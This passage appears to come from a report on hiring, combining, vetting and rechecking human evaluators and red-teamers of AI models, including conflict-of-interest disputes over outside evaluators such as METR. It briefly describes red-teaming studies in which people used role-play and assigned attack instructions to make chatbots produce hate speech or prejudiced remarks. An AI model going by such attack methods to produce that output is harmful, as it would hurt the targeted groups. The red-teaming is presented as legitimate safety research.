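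Callaham and Tercier conclude that all but the smallest journals should rate their reviews routinely. This amounts to choosing reviewers by track record instead of credentials, which works only if good reviewers stay good. García-Doval (2007), responding to the study in the letter *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, pointed out that the researchers hadn't tested this and asked them to do so.

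### Self-reported expertise in a hacking contest

Employers often ask applicants how much they know. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to such questions with their scores in a 24-hour contest. Contestants broke into deliberately flawed systems to recover hidden strings of text, and could use an AI assistant. The study included 41 of the 95 contestants, most of them undergraduates.

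People who reported high expertise in both security and the use of AI generally scored highest. Experience of earlier contests seemed to matter less. Eight of the ten top scorers had attended two or fewer, and four of those eight were competing for the first time. One person who had attended only one earlier contest, and who reported the highest level of security expertise, earned 60 per cent of a three-person team's points.

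The finding about earlier contests is weaker than it sounds. Of the 41 people in the study, 17 had never entered one and 19 had entered between one and four, so a top ten chosen at random would also have consisted mostly of people with little contest experience. The result for security knowledge is more convincing, since seven of the eight top scorers with little contest experience rated their security knowledge as at least intermediate, compared with 19 of all 41 people.

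The questions about AI were also more concrete than a self-rating. Tang and colleagues asked how many security problems people had solved with AI, which amounts to an unverified track record. Among people who reported little security knowledge, 91 per cent of those who reported plenty of AI experience solved several challenges, while 85 per cent of those who reported little AI experience solved one at most.

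Applicants to a safety lab may be less honest than the contestants, who gained nothing by exaggerating to researchers. Exaggerating could help an applicant get the job, so the lab could ask for numbers and examples that it can check.

### The case for credentials

Credentials are cheap to check. An employer can confirm a degree by contacting the university, while a human expert's attempt at a TasteVal task cost an average of $9,123 in pay and computing.

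Credentials are hard to fake if the employer checks them. An applicant can have an AI complete a take-home test, but a doctorate from 2019 was earned before today's models existed. This advantage will shrink if universities fail to keep AI from doing their students' work.

A company can also defend a credential to a regulator more easily than a test it invented, but requiring a credential can still be illegal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma, because the rule excluded far more Black applicants than White ones and the company hadn't shown that a diploma was related to the work.

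The most important argument for choosing evaluators by credentials and experience is that some judgments require specialist knowledge. When a model writes instructions for making a toxin, a layperson may rate fluent but useless instructions as extremely dangerous and dismiss short, technical ones that would work. Care and general intelligence can't fully make up for not knowing the chemistry. Qualified people understand what they are judging, though they can still disagree, as the three psychiatrists did over AI mental-health advice.

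The research also can't show what would happen if employers dropped credentials altogether. Callaham and Tercier's reviewers had finished their medical training nearly 16 years earlier on average, and 61 per cent were associate or full professors. The study compared experts with other experts, so it didn't measure how well a layperson would review a paper on emergency medicine. Everyone in ABC-Bench met the same requirements, so there is no way to calculate how much those requirements helped.

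This last defence works better for degrees than for years of experience. Most workforces include both newcomers and veterans, and studies that compare them still find almost no relationship between experience and performance.

### A minimum bar or a ranking

An employer can require a relevant doctorate and ignore how impressive it is, or it can rank candidates by the quality of their university, the length of their publication list and their years of experience. The case for credentials mostly supports requiring the doctorate, and the evidence from reviewers and ordinary workers counts mostly against ranking candidates this way.

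Suppose 100 people apply to judge whether models give dangerous help with biology, and half of them have a relevant doctorate. Thirty of those with the doctorate can recognise a laboratory protocol that would work, but only five of the others can. Requiring the doctorate raises the proportion of capable candidates from 35 to 60 per cent. If a test costs $200 per person, the requirement also saves $10,000, but it excludes five of the 35 capable people.

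The lab has to choose ten of the 50. If it ranks them by something unrelated to this ability, it can expect six of its hires to be capable. If it uses a test that 90% of capable people pass and 90% of the others fail, 29 people will pass, and 27 of them will be capable. Ten hires from that group would include about nine capable people.

The lab could also spend the $10,000 on testing the 50 people without doctorates. About nine would pass, but only four or five of them would be capable, because this group includes many more incapable people, a few of whom would pass by luck. So if a test is imperfect, the credential still provides some information after it. A second test would usually be fairer than rejecting all nine.

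Both the EU code and ABC-Bench allow "equivalent" experience, and a test gives employers a consistent way to decide what is equivalent. Without a test, recruiters have to judge from a CV whether four years at a biotechnology company are equivalent to a doctorate, and two recruiters could easily disagree.

Requirements should also match the task. An evaluator needs to know chemistry to judge advice about nerve agents, but doesn't need a degree to judge whether a chatbot was rude. Unnecessary requirements shrink the pool of applicants, and because the field is small, they may leave an employer with too few candidates.

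ByteDance required experts for *Xpertbench* to have at least three years' experience. About 61 per cent of them came from leading Chinese universities and specialist institutions, but the company still put all of them through its exam and trial task.

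## Combining the methods and assembling a team

An employer should usually add up candidates' scores on its best selection methods, and make a requirement pass-or-fail only when no other strength could make up for lacking it. Independence from the company being examined is one such requirement. An employer hiring several people should also check that they find different flaws, because the ten best candidates may all miss the same ones. The evidence on combining scores comes from other occupations, but the arguments about independence are specifically about AI evaluators.

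### Adding scores together

A weighted total adds up each candidate's scores, counting some more than others, so a strength can offset a weakness. With successive hurdles, a candidate has to pass each stage to reach the next.

With the best possible weights, a total of two scores has a validity of

*R* = √((*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₁₂²))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the validities of the two methods, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between their scores. The formula avoids double-counting whatever both methods measure.

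Structured interviews and job knowledge tests have published validities of 0.42 and 0.40. If their scores correlate at 0.30, the top of the fraction is 0.1764 + 0.1600 − 0.1008 = 0.2356, the bottom is 0.91, and *R* is about 0.51. If the scores were unrelated, *R* would be 0.58. If they correlated at 0.70, *R* would be 0.45, and the second method would hardly be worth adding. A lab that already has a good transcript test should therefore look for a method that measures something else rather than add another transcript test.

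The best weights in this example are 0.33 for the interview and 0.30 for the test. Equal weights would give the same validity to two decimal places, so a small lab doesn't need to estimate the weights exactly. But it shouldn't give equal weight to a method that barely predicts performance. If a lab added years of experience (validity 0.07) to interview scores and the two were unrelated, equal weights would lower the validity from 0.42 to 0.35. The lab also has to put scores on the same scale before adding them. If it marks the test out of 100 and the interview out of 5, the raw total will depend almost entirely on the test.

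Each additional method tends to add less validity. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods: structured interviews, scored life histories, and tests of mental ability, integrity, conscientiousness and situational judgement. The combination had a validity of 0.61, or 0.56 without the ability test. The situational judgement test has a validity of 0.26 alone, but its best weight in the combination was −0.13 because it overlapped so much with the other methods.

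### When to use hurdles

Hurdles waste information, because someone who barely passes counts the same as someone who excels. If a test has a validity of 0.40 and the lab records only whether each candidate scored in the top half, the validity falls to about 0.32. If the lab fails only the bottom tenth, the validity falls to about 0.23. Sackett and colleagues describe employers who set a very low pass mark on ability tests to reduce the gap between White and Black candidates. This worked, but it gave up much of the performance gain the test could have provided.

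A hurdle can also reject the better candidate. Suppose one person scores 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.2 below average in the interview, while another scores 0.6 above average on both. With the weights above, the first should perform about 0.54 standard deviations above average and the second about 0.38. A lab that required above-average scores on both would hire the second.

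Hurdles are still useful for saving money. The table uses the earlier example of an auditing body that hires 10 people from 100 applicants, using a job knowledge test and a structured interview with the validities above. Each gain is in standard deviations of performance, compared with hiring at random.

| How the body chooses | Interviews | Average gain per hire |
|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone, with no test | 100 | 0.74 |
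| Test everyone, interview the best 30, choose by interview | 30 | 0.84 |
| Test everyone, interview the best 30, choose by total | 30 | 0.88 |
| Test and interview everyone, choose by total | 100 | 0.89 |
| Keep the 50 with most experience, test them, interview the best 30, choose by total | 30 | 0.77 |

Testing first and interviewing 30 people gives nearly all the benefit of interviewing all 100. If two interviewers spend an hour with each candidate, this saves 140 hours of their time. The result in the third row is better than in the second because the body keeps using the test scores after the first stage. Employers easily forget to use the scores once they have met the candidates.

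### Who is lost when a credential comes first

On average, staging would exclude only one of the ten applicants with the highest totals from the interview, typically someone with a fairly ordinary test score who would have interviewed superbly.

If experience is unrelated to the other scores, the experience filter in the last row excludes five of the ten. These people never take the test, so the body won't find out whom it missed. They would include anyone like Anthropic's engineers with few formal credentials. The filter also cancels most of the test's benefit, since a gain of 0.77 is little better than the 0.74 from interviewing all 100 people without a test.

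Requiring a more informative credential excludes fewer capable applicants. In the earlier biology example, requiring a doctorate excluded only five of the 35 capable applicants. Even then, the body could add points for a doctorate instead of requiring one. If it can't give everyone the full test, the 20-minute version would probably be a better first stage than screening by years worked.

### Why the best individuals may not make the best team

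So far the calculations have treated each hire separately. But the value of a team that looks for flaws depends on what its members find together, and people with similar training may find mostly the same flaws.

Suppose a lab has two jobs to fill, so it plants 100 flaws in some material and gives it to three candidates. A finds 60, B finds 55 and C finds 35. A and C together find more flaws than A and B, the two highest scorers. A and B find 50 of the same flaws, so their combined total is 60 + 55 − 50 = 65. A and C have only ten in common, so theirs is 60 + 35 − 10 = 85.

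The rule for choosing the next member follows from this:

what a person adds = flaws the person finds − those the team has already found

B adds 5 flaws to those A found, and C adds 25. Once the lab has hired A and C, B can add at most those 5, and none if C also found them. The lab can also compare each pair's overlap with what chance would produce. If A and B found flaws independently, they would share about 33 and find 82 between them. They share 50, which suggests that they look in the same places.

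The lab can repeat the rule until it has filled every post, but this doesn't always produce the best team. If D finds flaws 1 to 50, E finds 51 to 100 and F finds 21 to 80, the rule picks F first, because F finds 60, and adding either D or E brings the total to 80. D and E together would have found all 100. But mathematicians have proved that a team chosen by the rule always covers at least 63 per cent of what the best team of the same size would cover. Using the rule is also far easier than comparing every possible team.

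Measuring overlap takes more test material than measuring individual skill. On a test with 16 planted flaws, A would miss about six, and the lab could judge C's contribution only on those. Although C finds 25 of the 40 flaws that A misses in the large set, C would still have about a 15 per cent chance of finding two or fewer of the six. Recording results by type of flaw and combining several tests would help. The lab should also weight flaws by severity, or it may hire someone whose 25 additional finds are trivial.

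The team collects its members' false alarms as well as their discoveries, so a lab should check C's precision before crediting C with those 25 extra flaws. The rule also doesn't suit a panel that rates severity, because such a panel combines opinions about the same output.

### Varied backgrounds

Employers often try to widen coverage by recruiting people from different backgrounds. Google DeepMind tested part of this idea in January 2024, on a model now long out of date. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 225 red-teamers who held 8,360 conversations with the model. Some red-teamers tried to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or both. Raters then judged whether the model had broken the rules, and the researchers compared the judgments of raters who belonged to the targeted group with those of raters who didn't.

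| Rule | Raters from the group who saw a violation | Other raters who saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters seemed more likely to object when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark.

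These figures show that the choice of raters can change the result, but not which raters were right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people have relevant expertise about insults to their own group and that their judgement carries more legitimacy. This is reasonable for hate speech, where the harm lies partly in how the group experiences it, but it wouldn't apply to judging whether a recipe for a toxin works. The comparison is also imperfect because 83 per cent of the conversations were rated by only one kind of rater, so the two sets of raters mostly judged different material.

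In STAR, matching red-teamers to the demographic group their attacks targeted made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. Half of the attacks on each group came from its own members and half from outsiders. However, success rates don't measure coverage, because two people who each succeed in 40 per cent of attempts may find the same flaws or completely different ones. STAR did not report which flaws members found that outsiders missed, or the reverse.

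Weidinger and colleagues got wide coverage partly by having software give each red-teamer a random combination of instructions, such as which rule to attack, which group to target and how aggressive to be. The conversations concentrated on the intended subjects. In two earlier exercises with looser instructions, one run by Anthropic and one at DEF CON, the conversations clustered around subjects such as malicious use and personal data. Those exercises used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a manager can at least keep red-teamers from all trying the same attacks by assigning them different ones. Recruiting a varied team can also be hard. Weidinger and colleagues couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted.

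A varied team may still have the wrong skills. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry. CSET (2025) warns that a company chooses testers according to its own predictions about what a model will do, and so may miss harms it didn't expect. It also warns that the aims of an exercise may not fit the testers' expertise, and that the testers may not resemble the people who matter, whether ordinary users or highly skilled attackers. These warnings come from practitioners and aren't backed by measurements of how often the problems occur. A simple remedy is for a lab to write down whom each test is supposed to imitate before it recruits, since a team of web-security specialists, for example, won't reveal much about what a lonely teenager would experience.

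Balancing a panel by background also has limits. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, from Forum AI, a firm that sells expert evaluations, argues that seeking a perfectly balanced panel can get in the way of finding independent thinkers who understand views other than their own. The firm is defending its own choices, but the coverage example supports the general point. C is worth hiring because C finds different flaws, and a lab can check this directly rather than guess from C's background.

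### Independence as a separate requirement

Even a brilliant evaluator is a bad choice to examine a company they own shares in. Independence should therefore be a pass/fail hurdle rather than part of the weighted total, where a high test score could outweigh a large shareholding. Independence doesn't replace skill, since a person with no ties to any lab may not know what to look for.

The companies also treat expertise and independence separately. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists them as different needs and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs, names independence and extra expertise as separate purposes of outside assessment. The EU's Code of Practice sets its own conditions for outside evaluators.

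People usually learn how frontier models fail by working with their developers. People argued publicly about this problem in 2026, mainly over METR.

### The dispute over METR

In September, Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no money from frontier labs.

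The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies, and compared the idea to supervisors in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR could not do this job. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees to examine a company with thousands, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

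Funding is also disputed. METR is funded by donations, refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies, and says it has never accepted funding from the companies themselves. It does accept a large amount of free use of their models, in the form of tokens. Gyges objects that labs sell tokens for cash, so a gift of tokens is worth a great deal. METR needs model access to run its evaluations, but it also uses the tokens for its wider research and engineering, so the gift goes beyond what the evaluations require.

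METR has responded to concerns about personal ties by saying that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. This answers any charge of secrecy, and critics have relied heavily on METR's own disclosures, but it doesn't settle whether friendship affects judgement. The reply about Christiano's appointment is similarly narrow, since it addresses the board seat but not the wider social circle.

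METR went on to assess Anthropic in the autumn, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding might please investors and alarm regulators, so it is hard to say whether it favours the company. Readers also can't check much of it, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The evaluators' independence matters more when readers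 have to take conclusions on trust.

The criticism extends beyond METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluation groups, and how investors in AI companies fund some of those charities. It borrows a test from METR's own conflict policy: would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less if the group published every detail of a conflict? The argument is about structure and public trust, and doesn't depend on anyone having acted dishonestly. That makes it hard to refute, but also unable to show whether any particular finding was wrong.

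### Conflict-of-interest rules for a small field

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research groups, has written its own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. One of its questions is whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company, recently advised it or hope to join it. One evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to that question was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures as evidence. But the evaluator had an obvious reason to please the company, and a better rule would have required that person to step aside.

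Other fields already have rules for conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Two American heart associations also count ties to competing companies, and let a panel member with such a tie join the discussion but not vote. An evaluation group could similarly let a former lab employee explain how the lab trains its models, but have someone else decide the report's conclusions.

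Rules about relatives can be narrow even at universities. MIT (2017) defines family as a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children, which leaves out a sister with a million dollars in shares, as well as the close friends and housemates at the centre of the METR dispute. No form can list every friendship, so METR's question about a reasonable outsider is a useful addition, as long as someone outside the group answers it.

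Strict rules cost skill. Suppose that 60 of the auditing body's 100 applicants have worked for or advised a frontier lab in the past four years, 15 of them at the company it is about to audit. Using the total of test and interview, and assuming that ties are unrelated to skill, it can expect these gains:

| Whom the body excludes | Applicants left | Average gain per hire |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0.89 |
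| People with ties to the company under audit | 85 | 0.85 |
| People with ties to any frontier lab | 40 | 0.65 |

The narrower exclusion barely lowers the team's expected skill. The broader one lowers it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and probably by more in practice, because people from the labs are likely to be better than average at this work. The loss is a good reason not to ban everyone with lab experience, but it hardly justifies letting people assess a company they left last month. A body that audits several companies can assign each person to one where they have no ties, though it must watch for people who want a rival to fail.

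Rules for individual evaluators can't fix how their organisation is funded. Apollo Research generally asks for payment at market rates. It refuses fees that depend on the result, turns down other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. METR does its work without payment. A paid evaluator may fear losing a client and an unpaid one may fear losing access, so both have some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into. This would make an evaluator's future income less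 dependent on its findings, as long as the companies didn't control who received the money.

### Security vetting and integrity tests

An evaluator with no conflicts could still leak a company's secrets or knowingly soften a report. Security vetting addresses the risk of leaks, usually by confirming a person's identity and work history and checking for criminal records, debts and undisclosed foreign ties. It can be slow and intrusive, so an auditing body should leave it until last and vet only the ten people it wants plus a few reserves. Requiring a government clearance that excludes foreign citizens would shrink the pool again and could leave a team without some of the languages it needs.

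Vetting can't predict everything a person will do, so employers also limit what each person knows. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. An evaluator who has seen only one company's safety tests can't leak another company's training methods. But someone who sees only part of the evidence may miss a flaw that is visible only in the full evidence.

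Integrity tests are a less reliable screen for honesty than they appear. Their average validity for predicting overall job performance is 0.31, but the standard deviation between settings is 0.20, so about a tenth of employers can expect a validity below 0.05 and another tenth above 0.57. These figures don't measure whether someone would tone down a finding about a friend's employer, and a candidate for an auditing job can easily guess which answers look honest.

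Even a fairly good test for dishonesty would work badly as a hurdle, because seriously dishonest applicants are probably rare. Suppose that two of the 100 applicants would falsify a report, and that a test catches half of such people but wrongly flags a fifth of the honest ones. It would flag one of the two, along with about 20 honest applicants, and the other dishonest applicant would pass.

An integrity test can still be worth including in the weighted total. Sackett and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.28 in the six-method total, second only to the structured interview at 0.39. The auditing body can better guard against a falsified report by having two evaluators with different ties read the same evidence and write their conclusions separately before comparing them.

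## How stable performance is, and how to keep and recheck good judges

Someone who is good at judging AI models this year will probably still be fairly good next year, but their hiring test score usually becomes less informative with time. How fast this happens depends on whether the employer chose them for lasting skills or for knowledge of current models. Nobody seems to have followed AI evaluators or red-teamers long enough to measure this decline, so the evidence comes from other jobs, students and laboratory tasks.

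### How much rankings change in a year

Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen (2005), in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency*, pooled studies that had measured the same employees' performance more than once. The ranking of two employees can reverse between measurements because one of them really improved or because the measure is noisy. Sturman and colleagues therefore estimated stability and test–retest reliability separately. Stability is the correlation between people's real performance in one period and in another. Test–retest reliability is how closely two measurements would agree if nobody's performance had changed.

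Over one year, stability ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. Test–retest reliability ranged from 0.83 for subjective measures, such as supervisors' ratings, in simple jobs to 0.50 for objective measures, such as counts of output, in complex jobs. An employer sees only the combined effect:

observed correlation = stability × test–retest reliability

The correlation between one year's results and the next year's is only 0.34 if the lowest figures are combined, and 0.71 if the highest are. Red-teaming is a complex job and confirmed flaws are an objective measure, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for red-teamers judged by the flaws they find. A yearly ranking of them would then change a great deal, even if most were about as good as before.

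Sturman and colleagues also found that the correlations fell as the time between measurements grew but levelled off above zero, so some differences between people seem to last.

### Whether hiring tests lose their validity

*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) collected 54 sets of results in which researchers had compared a predictor with the same people's performance at three or more points in time. The predictor's validity fell over time in 44 of them. The studies lasted from eight minutes of practice on a laboratory task to nearly 22 years.

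The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Validity dropped by an average of 0.15 between the first measurement and the last. Where Hulin and colleagues could correct for both unreliable measures and changes in the spread of performance, the median drop was 0.29 and the mean was 0.60, or 0.45 without the two most extreme cases. One of those two had a corrected drop of 1.21, which would take even a perfect validity of 1 below zero, so the correction probably failed there. Most studies didn't report reliability, so Hulin and colleagues estimated it from how well neighbouring measurements agreed. If people's performance really changed between those measurements, the estimate would be too low and the corrected drop too large. The uncorrected 0.15 is more trustworthy, though it averages drops over periods ranging from minutes to decades.

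Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the studies compared a hiring test with performance in a real job. They also complained that Hulin and colleagues' strict inclusion rules had excluded a large body of relevant data, such as studies that reported only two validities. These are good reasons not to apply the average drop to an actual workplace, but they don't show that validity holds steady there, and an employer would be unwise to assume it does.

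Law schools were an exception. At more than 20 of them, entrance test scores predicted students' grades less well each year, while undergraduate grades predicted them as well in the third year as in the first. Hulin and colleagues had no obvious explanation. Perhaps a record over several years reflects lasting habits, such as diligence, that a one-day test misses. If so, a red-teamer's track record might stay informative for longer than a test score, but this is a guess based on one profession.

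A test's validity could fall over time because people's abilities change or because their work does. An employer should retest people in the first case and rewrite the test in the second. Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, separated these causes using students who had taken ability tests in up to four consecutive years of high school and then completed four years of college. They compared old and recent scores as predictors of the same year's grades to see whether scores predict less well as they age. They also compared one set of scores with grades from successive years to see whether performance comes to depend on other things. The age of the scores made only a modest difference, and changes in what determined performance mattered much more.

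Hulin and colleagues describe competition as another possible cause. People who fall behind their coworkers may try harder, while those who are ahead may relax. The test would then gradually become worse at predicting who does best within the team, but the whole team might still outperform the applicants the employer rejected.

### A model of the decline

Suppose evaluators' rankings correlate at 0.8 from one half-year to the next. Suppose also that performance in each half-year depends only on the half-year before, and that a hiring test predicts later performance only through the first half-year's. Then

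validity after *k* half-years = starting validity × 0.8*ᵏ*

If a test's validity starts at 0.40, it falls to 0.40 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.16, after two years. After five years it is about 0.04, and the test is almost useless.

This model is too pessimistic, because it implies that rankings eventually become random. Mental abilities are a counterexample. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 205 studies of 87,408 people and found that 20-year-olds' scores correlate at 0.76 over five years. If each year depended only on the one before, the correlation over 59 years would be about 0.04, or about 0.12 after allowing for a test reliability of 0.90. But the paper cites a Scottish study that first tested children at age 11 and found a correlation of 0.67 over 59 years.

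Suppose half of the variation in evaluators' performance comes from a part that never changes, and the other half correlates at 0.6 from one half-year to the next. Overall rankings still correlate at 0.8 after half a year (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). After two years they correlate at 0.56, compared with 0.41 in the first model. The table shows what happens to a hiring test, depending on which part of performance it predicts.

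| Time since hiring | No lasting part | Test predicts both parts equally | Test predicts only the lasting part | Test predicts only the changing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The better test therefore depends on how long the person will stay. Over the four half-years of a two-year appointment, the test of the changing part has an average validity of 0.22, so a test of lasting skill with a validity of just 0.25 would be better. For a two-week red-teaming contract, the test of the changing part would be far better.

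### Lasting skills and knowledge that expires

Knowledge of particular attacks goes out of date as developers patch and replace their models. Careful reading, good judgement about probabilities and willingness to report bad news should stay useful whatever the model. Specialist knowledge probably falls in between. The chemistry of nerve agents doesn't change when a lab releases a new model, but evaluators may need to know more of it as models improve.

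This split is plausible, but no study has tested it on evaluators. Breit and colleagues' results support the idea that general abilities last, and Dahlke and colleagues' results suggest that old predictors can become less useful when the work changes. A little evidence also suggests that people can learn some attacks quickly. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 South Koreans, mostly from fields other than computing, received a 20-minute introduction and some optional prompt templates, then spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce prejudiced remarks about graduates of regional universities. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. One participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, a habit that might stop working after a single update. Getting a chatbot to insult someone is much easier than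 getting it to help with a weapon, so harder attacks may take far longer to learn.

If current tricks are easy to learn, a lab can hire for lasting skills and teach the tricks afterwards, but it will have to keep that training up to date. One safety researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) begins each working day by reading about new AI techniques and threats.

A lab could measure the split by testing its staff every six months and comparing the correlation over two years with the correlation over six months. To tell 0.41 from 0.56 reliably, it would need to follow about 190 people for two years, even with a perfect measure of performance. Only a group of employers sharing data could follow that many.

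### Rechecking people after hiring them

Hulin and colleagues suggest that employers may need to retest people regularly or claim less for their hiring tests. The college results suggest that a retest should use new material. An evaluator who passed a reasoning test at 25 would probably get a similar score at 30, so the lab would learn little from repeating the test.

The lab can check evaluators continuously by planting flaws in their ordinary work, but the results take time to accumulate. Suppose each evaluator unknowingly receives two planted flaws a week. Someone who finds 75 per cent in the long run could easily find anywhere from four to all eight in the first month, so a manager who reacted to monthly figures would mostly be reacting to luck. After half a year and 52 flaws, the estimate of that person's long-run rate is accurate to within about 12 percentage points.

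The lab should also retest everyone after a major change, such as a model with a new ability or a different kind of safeguard. A 90-minute test for 50 evaluators at $100 an hour would cost $7,500 in working time. The lab can then compare each person's result with the team's average. If the average hit rate falls from 75 to 55 per cent and one person's falls from 80 to 60, the new model's flaws are harder to spot and the whole team needs training. If only that person's score falls, it makes sense to test them again.

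Dismissals and promotions need a longer record. If a half-year's results have a reliability of 0.50, someone who scores one standard deviation below average has about a 16 per cent chance of being better than average. Averaging several half-years reduces the noise but brings in older results, which may no longer describe the person. The table shows the correlation between this average and real performance in the next half-year, under the same two models of change.

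| Half-years averaged | No lasting part | Half of performance lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

One to two years of results is about right in either case. If a new model has greatly changed the work, the lab should give older results less weight. If an evaluator falsifies a report, the lab should act without waiting for a year of results.

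If the lab also uses ratings, it should pool supervisors' ratings rather than colleagues', since *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found that supervisors agree with each other more than colleagues do.

Rotating people between subjects can reveal what the previous person missed. At one social media company in Ren and colleagues' study, each of four team members monitored a fixed list of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords, so a harm that matched none of them could go unnoticed. But rotation also wastes expertise. Zhang and colleagues found in earlier work that content moderators make better decisions as they develop specialist knowledge, for example in recognising terrorist material. A lab could keep its biologists on biology and rotate them between models, while moving people more freely between subjects that need less training.

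### Strain

Red-teamers have to imagine doing harm, often repeatedly and in detail. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teamer who takes on the persona of a sex trafficker or racist, invents a plan such a person might follow, and then judges what the model produces. Red-teamers who do this well are exposed to worse material. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, distress caused by acting against one's own moral code, and compare the risk to the loss of self that some undercover police officers experience.

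Their essay is not an empirical study, and they acknowledge that there is little research on red-teamers. They rely partly on the parallel with content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The parallel is closest for people who test for sexual abuse or violent extremism. It probably applies much less to someone who checks whether a model can write secure code.

Kim and colleagues provide some of the few measurements. Their 20 participants had all studied at the regional universities that the chatbots were insulting, and rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the 45 minutes. The average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, so if those changes followed a bell curve, about 86 per cent of people became more distressed. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount and participants thought less well of their group, but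 their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers were worried enough by five participants' reactions to recommend follow-up support. One participant described a pounding heart, and others felt shame or feared for their future.

The same people found the work worthwhile. Fourteen wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves. But those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (a correlation of −0.58). If that holds more widely, the work may put the most strain on the people employers most want to keep.

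The study had no comparison group and measured people only immediately afterwards, though nobody later reported lasting distress. The researchers had excluded applicants with signs of trauma, so an employer that doesn't screen could see worse reactions. Reactions could also be milder in most red-teaming, which doesn't involve provoking insults about oneself.

Management can add to the strain. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They found that employers gave the work disproportionately to marginalised people, particularly where it involved moderating harmful content and the organisation offered little support. A red-teamer at an outsourcing firm described generating fake news of weather disasters. Leaders first considered using it to promote the product, then angrily ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the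 red-teamer said, meaning the people who defend the system. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but red-teamers will soon produce fewer successful attacks if their employer punishes them for succeeding.

Employers can let people refuse subjects, take breaks and talk to others who do the same work. Zhang and colleagues also suggest training recruits on gradually more severe material, and turning realistic images into drawings so that people can recognise the harm without seeing all of it. None of these sources tests whether such measures help red-teamers. Offering a therapist may achieve little by itself. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teamers may avoid therapy because of stigma, insecure jobs or relentless performance targets, so an employer shouldn't treat low use of a therapist as evidence that red-teamers don't need one.

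Rechecking can itself become one of those pressures. A lab can reduce this pressure by telling staff that it plants flaws to test them, responding to disappointing results first with training, and keeping information about their mental health from managers who decide promotions.

### Pay, contracts and departures

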